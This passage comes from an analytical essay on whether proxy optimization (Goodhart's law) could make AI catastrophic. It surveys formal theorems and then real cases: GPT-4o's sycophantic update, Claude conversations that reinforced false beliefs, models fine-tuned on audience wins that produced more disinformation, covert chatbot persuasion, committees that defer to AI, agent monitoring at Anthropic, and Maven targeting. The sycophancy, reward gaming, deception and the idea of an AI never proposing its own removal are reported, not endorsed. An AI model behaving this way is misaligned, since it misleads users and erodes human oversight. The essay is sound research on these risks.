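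Real harm requires a connection between error and value, so that the candidates with the largest errors are also worse than average. The light-tailed and heavy-tailed results above assume no such connection. One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an informal version of the argument, called this assumption implausible, because people usually worry about Goodhart's law when a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models probably violate the assumption. They suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, even though the open models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They also give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but affects only mediocre candidates. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, and the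 gain stays limited however strict the selection becomes.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens without independence and distinguishes four outcomes as optimization increases. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the *benign* case, the goal still reaches its maximum, but the goal and proxy stop being correlated among the top scores. In the *weak* case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case, it falls to its minimum.

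If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among candidates that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The case is benign whenever a + c is positive. If a + c is negative, the goal falls as the score rises from the beginning, and a few trials would probably reveal this. A proxy that helps at first and does harm later, as in Christiano's stories, requires a more complicated relationship between the score and the goal.

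Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is low. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for large errors and a low goal, which approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The goal falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors suggest. So the thickness of the tail alone does not determine how much harm follows. One can also infer little about severity from the label "strong", since the goal loses only one unit in total, and the mathematics does not determine whether that unit means a worse chatbot or the end of humanity.

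*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and its error can grow along any of them. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error or work out in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need to set a limit on optimization before they reach that point.

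Their argument supports caution better than it supports the word "default". Not knowing which case applies is a good reason to leave a margin of safety, but it does not make the worst case likely. So far, mathematicians have proved harm only in examples they constructed to show it. People can also sometimes find the turning point by experiment. Where they can check the results later, as with software that either keeps working or breaks, they can increase the optimization pressure in steps and stop when quality drops. This fails when the damage is invisible or when the first serious failure leaves no chance to correct course.

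### How much a safe objective has to contain

In Marklund and colleagues' model from the previous section, strong optimization is dangerous for another reason: an objective can give a very capable system only limited information about what people want. Whether the model describes a catastrophe depends on how they define the term.

Their threshold lies between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best result people can expect with an ignorant system, and the *primordial value* is the best they can expect with a highly capable system that has an arbitrary goal. The definition allows a threshold just under the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" could be a slight deterioration. The severity comes from a separate assumption that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it. Under that assumption, competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal would destroy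 most of what people now have.

For the coding agent that runs an electricity grid, the contemporary value is the grid as its human staff run it today. An incompetent agent could hardly threaten that, because it could not write a software change that anyone would accept. Only a competent agent could tamper with the software's safety limits and tests. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers could rule out this failure, or any other they had thought of. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

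The size of that difficulty is easiest to see in the simplest version of their theorem, which spells out the bound of D/p bits. Suppose that each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p, independently of all the others. For a fully capable system to end up safe with probability v, its objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

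bits of information about people's wishes. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designers want a 99 percent chance of safety, this comes to 9.8 million bits. That is about 1.2 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. If only one outcome in 10^1000 is safe, it comes to about 400 megabytes.

These amounts are large for human feedback, since one comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and 9.8 million comparisons would be more than thirty times the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. But they are small compared with the text on which developers train language models, which also contains a lot of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues' estimate of terabytes is for describing one exact outcome, whereas the theorem requires only enough information to find some safe outcome, which could be far less. The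 requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, or if attainable outcomes are much rarer than one in a million. Safe outcomes could be that rare if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens to a company's software, because nearly all possible records are meaningless. Even then, the independence assumption exaggerates the problem. An objective that met the minimum could still be unsafe, because the information in it might be about the wrong things.

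The theorem also assumes that people's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes the system can bring about. In practice, people mostly want things that are within reach, and they already have many of them.

The system in the theorem is also a perfect optimizer, which finds the highest-scoring plan. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why training never produces one. A neural network of limited size may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the training data are finite, and training stops before it reaches even the best result the network could achieve. They treat this as an additional danger, because a system that does not quite pursue its stated objective might pursue something worse. But it also weakens the case that the objective itself would cause a catastrophe, since real systems may never find the highest-scoring plan. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that developers often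 stop training early and deploy systems that no longer learn, and that such systems are not explicitly optimizing an objective when people use them.

The assumption that designers fix the objective once, before the system learns about the world, may matter most. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh feedback k times during training. If each round behaves like the first and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

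R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far away, so ten rounds of feedback would allow ten times the gain before any decline. Gao and colleagues expected this to stop holding when the rounds become too short, and the calculation assumes that the people giving feedback can still recognize a good answer. Marklund and colleagues also propose continual updating as a remedy but leave open when it would work, which depends on whether people can still correct a system in time, the fourth premise.

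Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, describes a system under limited pressure. It maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from its starting behaviour),

where a larger λ means stronger optimization. However little information about people's wishes the designers can provide, there is some objective containing no more than that amount, and some level of λ, with which the system does better than the contemporary value. The same objective could be catastrophic for an unlimited optimizer. So a bad result in the limit does not imply a bad result at every level, which is the main reason to treat strength as a separate premise. The theorem offers little practical guidance, however. It does not give the right λ or the size of the benefit, which could be tiny, and the designers' own objective may not be one of those for which it holds.

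### The missing quantity

*Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson, distinguishes two versions of extinction-level Goodhart's law. The weak version is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization that takes and how the amount depends on the goal. Kovařík and colleagues take no position on whether the weak version is true and do not offer a quantitative one.

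The weak version is compatible with almost any forecast because it allows each goal to have its own danger point, and for some goals that point could lie beyond anything a real system will reach. Under a stronger version, a single level of optimization would be enough to make virtually every goal fatal, but that level would still be unknown. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that someone can accept the law and still doubt that AI is dangerous if they expect "sufficiently hard" optimization to be out of reach in practice.

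Kovařík and colleagues also explain why a number is so hard to find. They imagine someone arguing that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test that argument, however precise it is otherwise. The usual argument for the weak version similarly depends on a powerful system disrupting the environment people need and getting around the restrictions people place on the system. A useful model therefore has to contain an environment the system can disrupt, an outcome that represents extinction, and restrictions that are part of that environment. The normal and heavy-tailed distributions in this section and Karwowski's grids have none of these features, so they can show that a proxy stops working but not that anyone dies as a result.

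A rigorous answer also requires a model simple enough for experts to find the system's best strategies and prove that nothing else does much better. Each realistic feature added to the model makes this harder, and Kovařík and colleagues suggest that the dynamics behind extinction "might be invisible to current scientific methods". Experiments cannot easily solve this problem, because building an AI system powerful enough to test the claim would itself risk extinction.

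## Whether AI now in use optimizes that hard

Researchers can check whether AI systems already in use have begun to damage what people want. Three processes optimize these systems. Developers train a model on a reward before they release it. After release, they retrain it on users' ratings, often many times. Competing companies also tend to keep whatever attracts customers and drop the rest.

### Approval as a reward

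In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

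OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear).

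The tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. User approval was already part of the reward, so using it again to decide on the release was unlikely to reveal an error that it had caused in training.

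The episode fits the pattern in Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which a helpful proxy becomes harmful when a developer optimizes for it too strongly. It is weaker evidence of how much optimization causes how much harm, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much more sycophantic the model became or how much training had changed it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for a different assistant, Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared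 in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude rarely invented the false belief. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The classifier is also imprecise. It came within one level of human judgements more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates are low, but they amount to many conversations. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and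 colleagues assume for illustration, 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

These rates don't show that optimization caused the problem, but user ratings are more informative about the cause. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average, even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where the signs of harm often included regret. A developer who trained a model directly on such ratings would therefore discourage harm only when users noticed it, and otherwise encourage it.

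The share of rated conversations with these problems also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

They then tested optimization directly. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected the one scored highest by a preference model, a reward model trained on choices between answers. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, this applies about 2.5 nats of optimization pressure. At that pressure, selection neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers much. This preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so it left out less of what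 matters than a thumbs-up does.

### Competition for customers and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated market pressure. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama (8 billion parameters each), write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about the news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the results for harmful content, such as claims that a product's description did not support.

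The trained models won between 50 and 57.5 percent of their contests against the originals. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, a relative increase of 189 percent. One of these posts raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

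The link between higher sales and misrepresentation is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. The results for Qwen are a more serious problem. Under one method, its sales pitches won almost exactly half of their contests, so training had not improved sales, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Some of the harm may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from optimizing for sales. El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the gain was real for one task, but it doesn't test whether the rise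 in misrepresentation was also real.

The experiment applied very little optimization pressure. Choosing the better of two drafts moves a model by about 0.2 nats and can at most double how often any behaviour occurs. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, so the training must have moved the model further than the selection alone would have. Still, a measurable loss of honesty appeared after only one round of training on about a thousand examples, which is far from strong optimization.

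Social media companies have applied commercial pressure for much longer. They order people's feeds largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then judged all the tweets in random order.

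The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about the other side afterwards, by 0.17, and did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them. Users' choice of whom to follow cannot explain the difference, because the comparison feed contained only accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced the anger and hostility, but this proxy may also be flawed, since it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

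Even these feeds may get less engagement than they could. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives designed to make politics less hostile, which favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, with 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could reorder or replace posts. The alternatives reduced daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had already maximised time on the platform, the alternatives should not have increased it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and X may have had goals besides viewing time. Still, X apparently had not maximised this proxy, despite being a large company with a strong commercial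 motive and years of practice.

### How much people's views change

An angrier feed matters to the catastrophe scenarios mainly if it changes what people believe or do, and the largest early test found little sign of that. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change.

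Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that such a test may come too late. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was gone.

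So a null result from turning a ranking off does not prove that the ranking never had an effect. But the shift in opinion is hard to count as harm from a proxy, because a change of opinion is not in itself harmful and a platform's owner may want to promote certain views for reasons unrelated to engagement. Earlier research found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so a deliberate choice by him is a less complete explanation. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

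In experiments, changing the content directly does affect hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Some saw about 90 percent fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and their feelings toward the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. Others saw more such posts, and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. The changes had no significant effect on engagement.

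In Stray and colleagues' longer experiment, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the change undid roughly two and a half years of growth. This effect is small for one person, but it could matter across a whole country. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

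The effect might also be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have less reason to write hostile posts. These experiments all compare people who live in the same society and read many of the same authors, so they can miss harm that reaches everyone at once, including people who never use the platform.

A chatbot can argue with each user individually, which might give it more influence than a feed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in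 which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards.

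The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the users in the covert group never encountered it. When it did come up, the remarks were brief. Secrecy alone was less of a barrier. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Users in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, which is a commercial drawback of covert persuasion.

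This is reassuring about a company that wants to spread propaganda through its chatbot unnoticed, but less reassuring about proxies. The chatbot followed an instruction, and nobody trained it on whether its arguments worked, so the experiment did not test the persuasion by trial and error in Christiano's story. The chatbot also argued against what people believed. A model trained on approval would more often agree with them, as GPT-4o did, and the ratings in the Claude study suggest that users seldom object to that. One of Velez and colleagues' additional tests supports this. In it, a reward model that stands in for users' preferences scored covertly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Optimizing for approval may therefore discourage open propaganda but not flattery.

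### The distance from what theory requires

These studies found measurable harm, mostly in the direction that theory predicts, but none of it was close to existential in scale. One reason is that the systems mostly did more of what they already did. GPT-4o had flattered people before the update, Qwen had sometimes invented facts, and Twitter had always contained angry posts. Making a common behaviour more common takes very little optimization. The minimum shift needed to raise disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, for example, is about 0.02 nats.

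A catastrophe would require behaviour that today's systems almost never produce. The plan in the earlier example, which appears once in 10^100 tries, needs at least 230 nats of optimization, about 90 times as much as in Sharma and colleagues' test with 32 answers. This comparison is rough, because the dangerous plan might be much less rare and because OpenAI and the social media companies have not published how far optimization has moved their systems. Still, it suggests why strong results about unlimited optimizers are compatible with weak effects in practice.

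It also matters what the objective scores. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that score actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. Their theorems about catastrophe concern the first kind. A thumbs-up falls between the two, because the user gives it after a conversation but bases it mostly on what they have just read. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups gains little from changing anything outside the conversation, while a trading system scored on a year's profit would have far more to gain from doing so.

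Developers also deliberately limit how hard they optimize. They can penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, stop training early, or change the objective before the model has fully exploited it. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty fails when the proxy has heavy-tailed errors. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a release on its testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good.

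Competition could weaken these limits because they can reduce performance. El and Zou cite research in which penalties on drift reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning but also made the models perform worse. A company that loosens the penalty may get a better product, while much of the harm from misleading posts or advertisements falls on other people. OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, which shows how a favourable response from users can outweigh a warning that nobody has quantified.

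Longer training and longer tasks could raise optimization pressure much faster than competition among chatbots has. An agent that shifted by 2.5 nats with each decision would pass 230 nats in fewer than 100 decisions. Most such shifts would be harmless, because changes spread over unrelated decisions do not add up to a dangerous plan. But the experiments described here scored single answers, posts or conversations. None followed an agent that spent months raising a company's profit, so their small effects are much better evidence about chatbots and feeds than about such agents.

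## How much control would have to be delegated

The third premise, reach, requires flawed proxies to govern so much of society at once that nobody could intervene. An agent that spent months raising one company's profit could do great harm, but people outside the company could still intervene.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system order its stock and scores it on waste. The system learns to keep very little in the warehouse, and in a bad winter the shelves are empty for a week. Customers go to other shops, the chain loses money, and a manager changes the score. Now suppose every food company uses such a system. The banks score their systems on bad loans, so the systems cut off credit to farmers and shops as soon as they struggle. The courts score theirs on how quickly cases close, so complicated disputes over undelivered food are dismissed. The army scores its system on cost, and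 the system has sold the spare trucks. The first supermarket's mistake stayed small because the rest of society still had spare capacity, but all of these systems cut it because it looks like a pure expense in a normal month.

### Failing together

Wide use is more dangerous if the systems fail at the same time. If ten food distributors each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is one in 10^20. If all ten run copies of one model and fail together for the same reason, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

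Buying from several AI companies may help less than it seems to, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally turned to extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Researchers who tested 12 later models found similar behaviour. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a shared tendency in a war game does not mean that real systems would fail at the same time. Still, the results give reason to doubt that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

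Shared failures can also be easier to notice and repair. OpenAI was able to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because users could see the problem and the company had an older version to go back to. Going back would not work if the failure disabled the people or equipment needed to do it. Christiano's slow failure may go unnoticed, since even systems that share no code can all neglect the same thing if none of their owners can measure it.

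### Advice, execution and unreviewed decisions

People can delegate to AI to different degrees. When an AI system gives *advice*, a person decides what to do. In *execution under review*, the system acts, but a person checks the work and can reject or reverse it. In an *unreviewed decision*, the system decides and acts without anyone checking. The category depends on what people do in practice. A loan officer who approves 500 recommendations a day without reading them is officially taking advice, but the AI is making unreviewed decisions.

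Of the catastrophe stories, Christiano's slow failure requires the least delegation. Legislators could write their own speeches and vote on every bill, and still lose control if AI-generated arguments shaped what they and their voters believed. In his story of the patched reward functions, AI systems at first act under review, but the ending requires them to have unreviewed control of the sensors and of enough armed force to stop anyone who intervenes.

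Critch's production web requires the most delegation. The firms need not run the whole economy, but the part they run without human help must be able to supply itself. Gradual disempowerment falls somewhere in between, since people may keep signing laws and contracts long after they have stopped deciding what those documents contain.

### A committee that follows advice

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a paper from the policy research organization RAND (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), tries to make this kind of loss measurable. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed,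 how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If some members always vote as one AI system advises, the system in effect controls their votes.

| Members who follow the AI | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions without the AI | Average human share |
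|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When two members follow the AI, the other three can overrule it only if they all agree, and the AI needs the support of just one of them to prevail. When a third member starts to follow it, the AI decides everything. The human share drops from 62.5 percent to zero, a much larger change than someone who had watched the first two steps might have expected. The committee has reached what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

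The AI can dominate decisions even if members don't always follow its advice. Suppose each of the five independently accepts its advice in 80 percent of decisions and thinks the rest through. At least three will then accept the advice 94 percent of the time, which is a majority even if the others vote against it. If each accepts the advice 90 percent of the time, the figure rises to 99 percent. These figures overstate the danger if members look harder at advice that seems wrong, and understate it if they all grow careless at the same time, for example near a deadline.

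Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human control. Organizations can remove people from decisions, or they can give AI systems decision-making power, which is roughly what the committee's followers do. The AI can also control the agenda by choosing which options people see. If it cuts 40 proposals to a shortlist of three, the members may vote independently, but they compare only 3 of the 780 possible pairs. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest mechanism because people would not know what the AI had left out.

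The terminal state, in which there is only one minimal coalition, does not by itself show that humans have lost control. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has only one, made up of all its members. Anyone using the model therefore has to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The result is also not necessarily permanent, because the AI loses its majority as soon as one of the three followers starts thinking independently again.

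Boudreaux expects the loss to be irreversible for mostly practical reasons. People may no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would be disruptive. He adds that the AI systems, once in control, might not give power back. A system that only optimizes a proxy would not be trying to keep power, but it might never propose its own removal, because that would not raise its score.

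Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. A low override rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody reads it. A bank could find out which by inserting some recommendations it knows to be bad and counting how many its staff reject. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

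### How much work people delegate now

According to Anthropic figures reported by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's research Claude directs, as distinct from how much code it writes. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. "Leading" roughly means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.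 In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

That is a very fast rise, though the measurement is open to question because an AI system judged how much of the work AI had done. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation.

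The amount of code is an even poorer guide to progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The figures for code and progress use different starting dates, but a 45-fold increase in code clearly did not bring anything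 like a 45-fold increase in progress.

At Anthropic, software already does nearly all the checking of AI agents' individual actions, while staff supervise the projects and judge the results. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. According to IT之家, a separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent.

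Outside the company, it seems to be common for AI to carry out work that people review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude's programming tool and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes another study, in which people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations.

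None of this delegation is nearly as extensive as the production web scenario requires. Software work is unusually easy to delegate because engineers can run tests and restore an earlier version, and AI companies are likely to delegate far more to AI than farms or courts do. But the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months, so low levels elsewhere today are weak evidence of how much will be delegated in the next few years.

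### The Maven system in the Iran war

The military has also delegated much work to AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Each review could take longer than that, because many teams worked in parallel and planners may have picked some targets long before. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was exceedingly short.

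On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. AI's role is disputed. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

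Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. A person may have approved the strike without enough time or information to find the mistake, which would make the review a formality. It would also be hard to tell whether the human or the software had made the decision. Outdated intelligence can mislead people without AI, too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

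Feldstein's broader criticism was that the military used these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The target count had become a proxy for victory. It reached 13,000 within a month, and by July the US commander had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping. American commanders had also run short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, so AI mostly sped up an old mistake.

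Maven is good evidence that a military will rely on AI for lethal decisions before anyone has shown that its checks work. In March, weeks after the school strike, the Pentagon made the system a permanent, formal programme. Hudson (2026) objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. However, the war is not an example of a proxy catastrophe, because political leaders chose to start it and could still stop using the software.

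### Whether competition forces people to delegate

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time a task requires. This makes skipping review much more tempting, even though it is as useful as before. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and a colleague needs nine minutes to check it. Skipping the check saves about 1.5 percent of the time. If an AI system does the same task in one minute, the same check takes up nine-tenths of the time, and a competitor that skips it can finish ten times as many tasks one after another.

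Anthropic's position shows some of this pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, while METR was finding that his company had sped up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the building of better AI. Companies warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic intends to do than of whether it would lose.

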